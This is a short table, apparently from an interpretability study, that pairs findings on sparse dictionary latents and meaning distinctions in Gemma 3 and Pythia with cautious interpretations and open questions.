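| The ordering rate rises, but the large model doesn't divide the small model's latents more often than the reverse. | Larger models distinguish meanings better. Whether they use narrower features remains open. |
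| The gap grows in the dictionaries but not in the activation vectors. | Open: the distinction may occupy too few directions to affect the distance, or the dictionaries may have created it. |
| The gap grows in Gemma 3 but not in Pythia. | Open: the cause may be training data rather than size, or the effect may need models larger or better trained than Pythia. |
| Exchanging subject and object doesn't separate sentences in any model. | Nothing, because the measurement is too insensitive. |
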